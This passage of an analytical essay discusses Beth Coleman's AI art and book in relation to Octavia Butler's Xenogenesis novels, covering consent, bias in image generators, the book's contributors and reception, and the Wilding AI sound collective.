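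In a 2005 interview, Butler read a verse she had written about people who repeat what they hear until, without thought or intent, "we make mere echoes of ourselves". CUNY's *What's the Art in Artificial Intelligence?*, a workbook with a chapter on Coleman, prints the verse with a question for students about what kind of repetition AI typically produces. Butler's verse criticises echoing without intent. By that standard, the criticism doesn't apply to OBAI, because Coleman put thought into it, even if the GAN at its centre is a device for making echoes.

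### Image generators after GANs

GANs were already becoming less popular when the exhibition opened. In *KI-Kunst als Skulptur*, Offert bases a historical thesis about AI art on the move away from GAN-based methods. In Le Random's *Minne Atairu on Shaping Our Own Image*, Atairu groups StyleGAN, a GAN that artists often used, with "rigid, brutal systems" that have lost popularity. Most of the systems that replaced GANs take written instructions. Many use diffusion, in which a model learns to remove noise from a picture in small steps and a user's text guides the result.

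Written prompts make the systems much easier to use. American Artist, an artist who also works with Butler's life and writing, described an example to the Los Angeles Times (2023). They wanted to know what a chicken coop on the Butler family's land in Apple Valley, California, had looked like before it burned down, probably in the early 1950s. They gave the image generator Midjourney a written prompt, their own photographs from the site and pictures of other coops. They wanted a plausible likeness of something lost, so it helped that the model reproduces familiar patterns.

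The change is less helpful for Coleman's purpose. An artist who trains a GAN chooses the pictures it learns from, whereas someone who types a prompt usually relies on a company's choice. The prompt also brings back the named categories that Coleman wanted to avoid, since a user asks for "a woman" or "an alien" and gets what the model has learned to associate with those words. Bruhn and Weinstock (2025), in *Generativität*, a German collection on generative images, describe systems that can make even surreal scenes look like photographs while reproducing the stereotypes in their training pictures. An artist can still retrain some of the newer models on her own collection, but she would be adding to what a company's model had already learned.

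### AI in the place of the Oankali

The Oankali suit Coleman's question because they offer survival, health and kinship in a trade that changes them too. In *Dawn*, an Oankali describes humans as "horror and beauty in rare combination". The Varsity reported that M. Murphy reversed this description at the launch of Coleman's book to compare AI with the aliens.

The Oankali also resemble both kinds of AI that Coleman contrasts. They are generative because they combine genes to make children that neither species could have had alone. They are also predictive because their belief in a human Contradiction is a forecast about every independent human society. A lender does something similar when it uses a model to reject everyone in a district because of the district's past. Coleman's term "the colonial sublime" fits the Oankali because they present their judgement of humanity as a biological fact.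 Butler never shows what becomes of the Mars colony, so the novels leave the prediction untested.

Several critics regard the Oankali as colonisers. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *PART FOUR of Imagining Alien Sex* calls the trilogy a tale of "mass alien abduction and colonization". Dayal argues more specifically that it is a theory of settler colonialism, in which newcomers take land and stay, unlike colonialism that mainly exploits local labour. The Oankali settle the Earth, take its resources and set the terms on which humans may remain.

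If Dayal is right, the novels give readers little reason to want to live with an alien intelligence, and OBAI would work better as a warning about who sets the terms. Dayal also discusses the critic Mark Rifkin, who objects that Xenogenesis treats humanity as a single people and loses the differences between human societies. That objection applies with more force to AI, because some people own the systems and others are refused loans by them. Coleman recognizes this difference, but a story about one species meeting another can hide it.

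Other readings give more weight to partnership. Dayal notes that critics who focus on race tend to emphasise the Oankali's admirable traits, such as care for the environment, nonviolence, communal democracy and families that do not follow human norms. The Oankali also have no fixed identity to defend, which appeals to readers who distrust racial categories. Dayal counts the feminist theorist Donna Haraway among these critics, though Haraway also compared the captives on the Oankali ship to Africans on Atlantic slave ships. The publisher's description of Coleman's book is closer to the hopeful readings, with its themes of kinship, community, survival and transformation.

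On this reading, the blended figures in *Alice* show something to hope for, and a good relationship with AI would change both parties. In a small example from OBAI, Coleman's choice of pictures shaped what the model produced, and the *Alice* images then led her to make oil paintings. Unlike Lilith, though, Coleman could stop whenever she liked.

### The problem of consent

Anyone who reads the trilogy as hopeful has to account for Lilith's forced pregnancy and the resisters' infertility, and mutual change does not excuse either. The pregnancy also affects how one sees *Alice*, a portrait that merges a Black woman with a non-human being. The portrait could show a chosen kinship or what Nikanj did to Lilith, and viewers cannot tell which from the image alone.

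The Oankali can say that their forced bargain was better than extinction, because no humans would have survived without them. AI companies lack this defence, since no AI system has rescued humanity from a comparable disaster. The case for asking people first is therefore stronger with AI than in the novels, even though the harm in the novels is far worse.

Formal freedom to refuse would not be enough either. The resisters are free to refuse the Oankali, but only by giving up having children. Someone who objects to automated credit scoring may have to go without the loan. Akin's answer was the Mars colony. The equivalent for AI would be a workable alternative, such as a lender whose staff assess the application. Coleman's 2021 essay allows for outright refusal of some military uses, but in her call to make AI wilder she says little about people who would rather not take part.

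The same question applies to Coleman's materials, because she collected other people's pictures to make something new, much as the Oankali collect genes. Using pictures is much less serious than using people's bodies, and many artists borrow from others. But the university's accounts do not identify the artists whose work went into the data sets, or mention whether Coleman asked their permission.

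## The contributors, the reception and the later work

The other contributors to Coleman's book come from music, architecture, theoretical physics and the study of science. The publisher's page does not show who wrote about which of the book's four themes (black computing, indigenous AI, relational time and the hum of digital repetition). The contributors' other work suggests some matches, but these are inferences.

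### JJJJJerome Ellis

Ellis's stutter takes the form of blocks, in which the voice stops while the speaker is still trying to say a word. In *The Clearing*, Ellis (2022) calls these silences clearings, like an open space reached on a path through a forest. In one example, Ellis telephones a bookstore and blocks before saying a title. The bookseller asks whether anyone is still there, then hangs up. Ellis calls back, explains the stutter, and this time says the title. Ellis therefore asks whether a stutter exists between two people as well as in the speaker's body.

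This idea would suit "relational temporalities", because a pause is only too long in relation to what a listener expects. The theme of the "hummmm" also sounds like Ellis, who spells blocked words with long runs of a single letter and often composes with loops and drones. In SAIC's *JJJJJerome Ellis on Time, Stuttering, and the Archive*, Ellis compares a drone, or sustained sound, to a crowbar that pries time open. In Ellis's piece "Like as the stag", a flute repeats a two-beat figure before a piano enters with a sixteen-beat loop. The flute figure plays eight times in each piano loop, each time against a different part of it, so exact repetition produces new combinations. A machine's repetition can also produce something new if something else changes around it.

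The essay also complicates Coleman's tendency to connect prediction with control and wildness with freedom. Slaveholders in the American South generally kept the clocks for themselves and announced the time with bells and horns. Enslaved people who knew that the nightly check came at eight could plan an escape around it, so the planter James Henry Hammond told his overseers to vary the hour. Someone who applies for a loan is likewise usually better off knowing how the lender's model will behave.

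### V. Mitch McEwen, M. Murphy and Lee Smolin

McEwen is the contributor most likely to have written about black computing. The architecture journal JAE lists her as an assistant professor at Princeton and director of Princeton Black Box, a research group on architecture and technology. In a book chapter excerpted in *Black Box published in new book on Material Variance*, she proposes to work "at the intersection of algorithms and Black culture". The excerpt begins with al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century Baghdad mathematician who listed more than 2,400 cities by latitude and longitude, and whose name gave us the word "algorithm". McEwen counts at least 700 years of algorithms between his work and Descartes's geometry in the seventeenth century, and concludes that algorithms have a long history outside the West and before the plantation.

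This history counters the view that computing is Western by nature, but it does not show that algorithms are liberating, just as Ronald Fisher's eugenics does not show that classification is always oppressive. McEwen's remarks on growth bear more directly on AI. Drawing on Mae-ling Lokko's work on sugar, rice, cotton and wheat, she argues that scaling up a system reproduces it as it is. A company that improves a model only by training it on more of the internet runs a similar risk.

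"Indigenous AI" is the obvious match for Murphy's text, given Murphy's post and research on Indigenous science, but a scholar's field and Métis identity are weak evidence of what one text is about. Murphy's earlier book *The Economization of Life* (2017) is also closely connected to Xenogenesis. It traces how twentieth-century population planners put an economic value on preventing births, and the Oankali likewise decide who may have children by reasoning about the future of a whole population.

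Smolin could also have written about relational time, since he defends a relational physics, in which things have a place and a moment only in relation to other things. Ellis writes that time is plural under special relativity. This is true in one sense, because a clock that passes an observer at 60% of the speed of light advances only 48 minutes for each hour on the observer's own clock. But in *Time Reborn* (2013) Smolin argued for a single present throughout the universe, which most physicists think relativity rules out. The two contributors may therefore mean quite different things by relational time.

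In *The Autodidactic Universe* (2021), Smolin and six colleagues explored the idea, still speculative, that the universe might have learned its own physical laws much as a neural network learns through training. "Autodidactic" means self-taught, so the idea resembles the unsupervised learning that Coleman admires.

### The launch

The book's launch on 2 November 2023 included two public conversations. In one, "The Liberation Project", Alessandra Renzi, a Concordia University professor who studies technology in research and activism, talked with Coleman about racial bias and what might prevent it. The Varsity's report of the event also mentions artists who put deformities and irregularities into their work so that programs cannot easily categorise it. The tactic has little effect if few pictures use it. If one training picture in a hundred is irregular, a model that copies the proportions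 of its data will make about one irregular picture in a hundred.

The other conversation, "With and Against", was between Murphy and Romi Morrison, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who works on art, community and land use. Besides applying the Oankali's description of humans to AI, Murphy suggested that people might work both with and against AI towards liberation. This is more guarded than partnership because it leaves room for resistance. For instance, a community could use a model to search its own archives while fighting a lender that uses a model to refuse loans to the community's members.

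Morrison argued that people have a strained relationship with AI because every input leads to a unique outcome that they cannot predict. This unpredictability is partly designed. A trained GAN makes the same picture whenever it receives the same noise, but the program draws new noise each time. Its output can still be predictable in bulk. If a generator draws a square Earth 80% of the time, nobody can be sure about the next picture, but a batch of 100 will contain between 72 and 88 square Earths about 95% of the time. Bias is usually a pattern across many outputs, so a system can surprise each user and still show the same bias toward a group.

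In *Voluptuous Disintegration*, an essay on Black computational thought, Morrison had already warned that universities and technology companies are good at absorbing their critics. Demands for a fundamental reckoning with computing become new kinds of professional expertise, which Morrison, borrowing a phrase from other scholars, calls "economies of virtue". The warning applies well to OBAI, which Google supported. That support does not make Coleman's criticism wrong, but it gives readers a reason to ask what Google changed in response.

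### Press, museums and teaching

The book has received publicity and some attention from teachers, but apparently little critical discussion. A general web search found no review in an art, science fiction or technology studies journal, though it could have missed one in a small publication. The bookseller Printed Matter's page for the book repeats the publisher's description.

Brande Victorian's Teen Vogue article came out on 30 May 2023, four months before the book, and was about inclusivity in AI more broadly. In its summary, the Black Research Network presents Coleman as an expert with a forthcoming catalogue. The Varsity covered the launch sympathetically and explained some of the technology, but did not assess the book's texts.

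On 10 April 2024 Coleman spoke on a panel at the Whitney Museum in New York with the film director Bennett Miller, the artist Mimi Ọnụọha and the painter David Salle. According to the museum's *Hand In Hand* (2024), an exhibition about Harold Cohen's program AARON inspired the panel, which discussed artists' control over AI as well as the technology's corporate structures and blind spots. The invitation shows that a major museum took Coleman seriously as an artist who uses AI. The museum's notice does not mention her book.

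In February 2025, Emily Verla Bovino, an art historian at York College, City University of New York (CUNY), published a free workbook on AI and art that includes a chapter on Coleman. It directly follows the chapter on Butler, and CUNY's catalogue lists Coleman among the workbook's eight featured artists and thinkers. In the Butler chapter, the workbook pairs Butler's verse about people who become "mere echoes" with Gwendolyn Brooks's poem for Harold Washington, Chicago's first Black mayor, whose steps Brooks calls "echo-makers". Students compare an echo that repeats without thought with one that carries a person's influence forward, then look for both kinds in the artists' work. The exercise lets them judge OBAI without relying on Coleman's own vocabulary.

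### Wilding AI

In 2024 Coleman and Maurice Jones, a curator and researcher in Montreal, founded Wilding AI, a collective that works mainly with spatial sound. The members say on KMDI's project page that they misuse, hijack or break AI systems that generate media. Coleman's 2021 essay treated wildness as a quality of the AI itself, but here it is something people do with a program. This change avoids one of the essay's difficulties, since nobody has to give up control of the system.

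The collective kept much of the essay's theory. Goethe-Institut, the funder, subtitles its project page, *Wilding AI*, "Towards an Undercommons for Sonic AI Futures", apparently referring to Harney and Moten's book. The page also repeats Coleman's wish for an AI that can pass through "junctures that are idiotic until they are not", as a Go program may play a move that looks foolish until it wins.

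The first public lab took place at the MUTEK festival in Montreal in August 2024. According to seminar slides from Victoria University of Wellington, the participants developed guidelines for memory in large language models. Programs that controlled sounds could then build a long-term memory, which the participants turned into recipes, then code and finally movement.

After a stop in Mexico City, the project ran in Berlin from 23 to 26 January 2025, just before the CTM music festival. MONOM's *Wilding AI Lab* describes the programme. Coleman and Jones led the first day, on storytelling and language models. The artist Portrait XO taught generative sound on the second, and Alexandre Saunier, an artist who works with light and autonomous systems, presented the collective's tools for moving sound on the third. The morning sessions were free and open to the public, and in the afternoons twelve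 artists chosen from an open call experimented. On the last day they performed in duos for an audience. In *Ninon & Jun Suzuki x Wilding AI Lab*, one participant, Devis, posted a spatial sound sketch from her first collaboration with Suzuki.

K. Verlag's *Join Beth Coleman wilding AI experimentation during CTM Berlin festival* (2025) says that the first day of the lab drew inspiration from the book. The notice also says that large language models drove the book's processes, whereas The Varsity described a GAN, which is a different kind of system. The publisher may have been describing the older project in terms of the newer technology.

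The collective's main finished work is *Feral Frequencies*, a sound composition that followed a two-week residency at the Université de Montréal. MUTEK's *Wilding AI presents Feral Frequencies* (2025) announced a performance on 19 August 2025 at a Montreal venue with 93 speakers, and the European premiere followed at MONOM on 12 September. One of the composition's four themes, "Breaking Machines / Making Kin", returns to kinship, a theme found throughout OBAI.

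According to IRCAM Forum's *FERAL FREQUENCIES by Wilding AI*, the language models do not generate the sound. They work inside music software and control features such as its movement in three dimensions. A composer might ask for a sound that circles the listener and slowly rises, for example, and a model could answer with a path:

$$x = 2\cos t,\quad y = 2\sin t,\quad z = 0.1t$$

If distances are in metres and *t* is in seconds, the sound stays two metres from the centre, completes a circle about every 6.3 seconds and rises about 63 centimetres on each turn. The audio system calculates what each speaker must play to make the sound seem to follow that path.

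This is a sensible place to look for strangeness. A language model has been trained on a great deal of ordinary prose but probably far fewer descriptions of how a sound should move round a room, so it has less of a norm to follow. A bad answer also does little harm, because the artists can delete it. But a model might still keep producing circles and spirals. The collective could find out by giving it the same prompt many times and measuring how much the paths differ, but its public descriptions include no such test.

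Most accounts of the results come from people involved. Jones and Saunier (2025), both members of the collective, follow the project from its start to the Berlin lab in *Wilding AI como creación-investigación colectiva* and present it as resistance to a statistical and aesthetic "middle ground". The collective also released its own documentary in November 2025. In a notice titled *Wilding AI*, Zurich University of the Arts (ZHdK) announced a further residency for 21 to 26 September 2026, with two open studios and a closing performance.

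### American Artist and Chaz Arnett

American Artist uses AI to explore Butler's life rather than her aliens. They used Midjourney to make pictures of a lost chicken coop, as part of a larger project about Butler and California. In the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI-generated art help us understand the future Octavia Butler saw?*, they explain that Butler's grandmother Estella moved from the South to California in the 1930s and kept chickens in Apple Valley. Butler remembered being carried out as a small child when the place burned one night, and Artist thinks this memory may help explain why fire recurs in her novels. Artist sees the coop as a symbol of a family's effort to make a home after migration.

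No photograph of it survives. Artist found some ruins in the area but could not tell whether they belonged to the family's house, and says only that the generated images "maybe resemble" a coop of that time. The hedge matters because viewers could mistake a convincing picture of a real place for evidence, which is not a risk with Coleman's hybrid figures. Artist calls the works studies, and the newspaper labels them as AI-generated.

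Chaz Arnett, a law professor at the University of Maryland, draws a darker lesson from Butler than Coleman does. *Dystopian Dreams, Utopian Nightmares* (Arnett, 2024) focuses on Butler's *Parable* novels, in which a young woman named Lauren Olamina tries to survive in a violent, collapsing California. She founds a belief system on the idea that people change whatever they touch and that it changes them in return. Coleman finds hope in this kind of mutual change, but Arnett points out that in Olamina's world the human drive to divide and destroy stays the same while everything else changes.

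He combines this with the legal scholar Derrick Bell's claim that racism is a permanent part of American society. On this view, race takes a new form with each new technology, and the law adapts in ways that preserve it. A court might forbid a lender to consider race, for example, but allow a model that reaches much the same decisions from postcodes. If Arnett is right, stranger and more inventive AI would not help much as long as the same institutions owned it and wrote the rules. But the claim that racism is permanent is hard to test, because a believer can treat any improvement as racism in a new form.

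Arnett also asks who does the work behind AI. He recalls a palace in Marlon James's novel *Black Leopard, Red Wolf* where doors and chairs seem to move by themselves. A visitor breaks through a wall and finds an enslaved child tied to the ropes that move them. Arnett compares this to generative AI, which depends on thousands of hidden and often exploited workers. Coleman's interest in machines that learn without labels can draw attention away from such people. Companies still pay workers to rate the answers of models that first learned from unlabelled text.

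Arnett still does not tell readers to give up on the technology. He proposes four values to guide policy and resistance: ustopia, Margaret Atwood's word for a mixture of utopia and dystopia; sankofa, a Ghanaian idea of recovering what is useful from the past; data justice; and data power. He also thinks Afrofuturism is necessary for imagining how AI could serve Black futures, which brings him closer to Coleman than his title suggests.

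They differ most clearly in the alien bargains they choose. In Bell's story "The Space Traders", which Arnett discusses, aliens offer the United States wealth and advanced technology in exchange for all its Black citizens, and the country votes to accept. The Oankali make their demand of every human survivor, whereas Bell's Americans profit by giving other people away. His story is closer to what happens when an automated system turns down a loan applicant, because the lender keeps the savings and the applicant goes without the loan.
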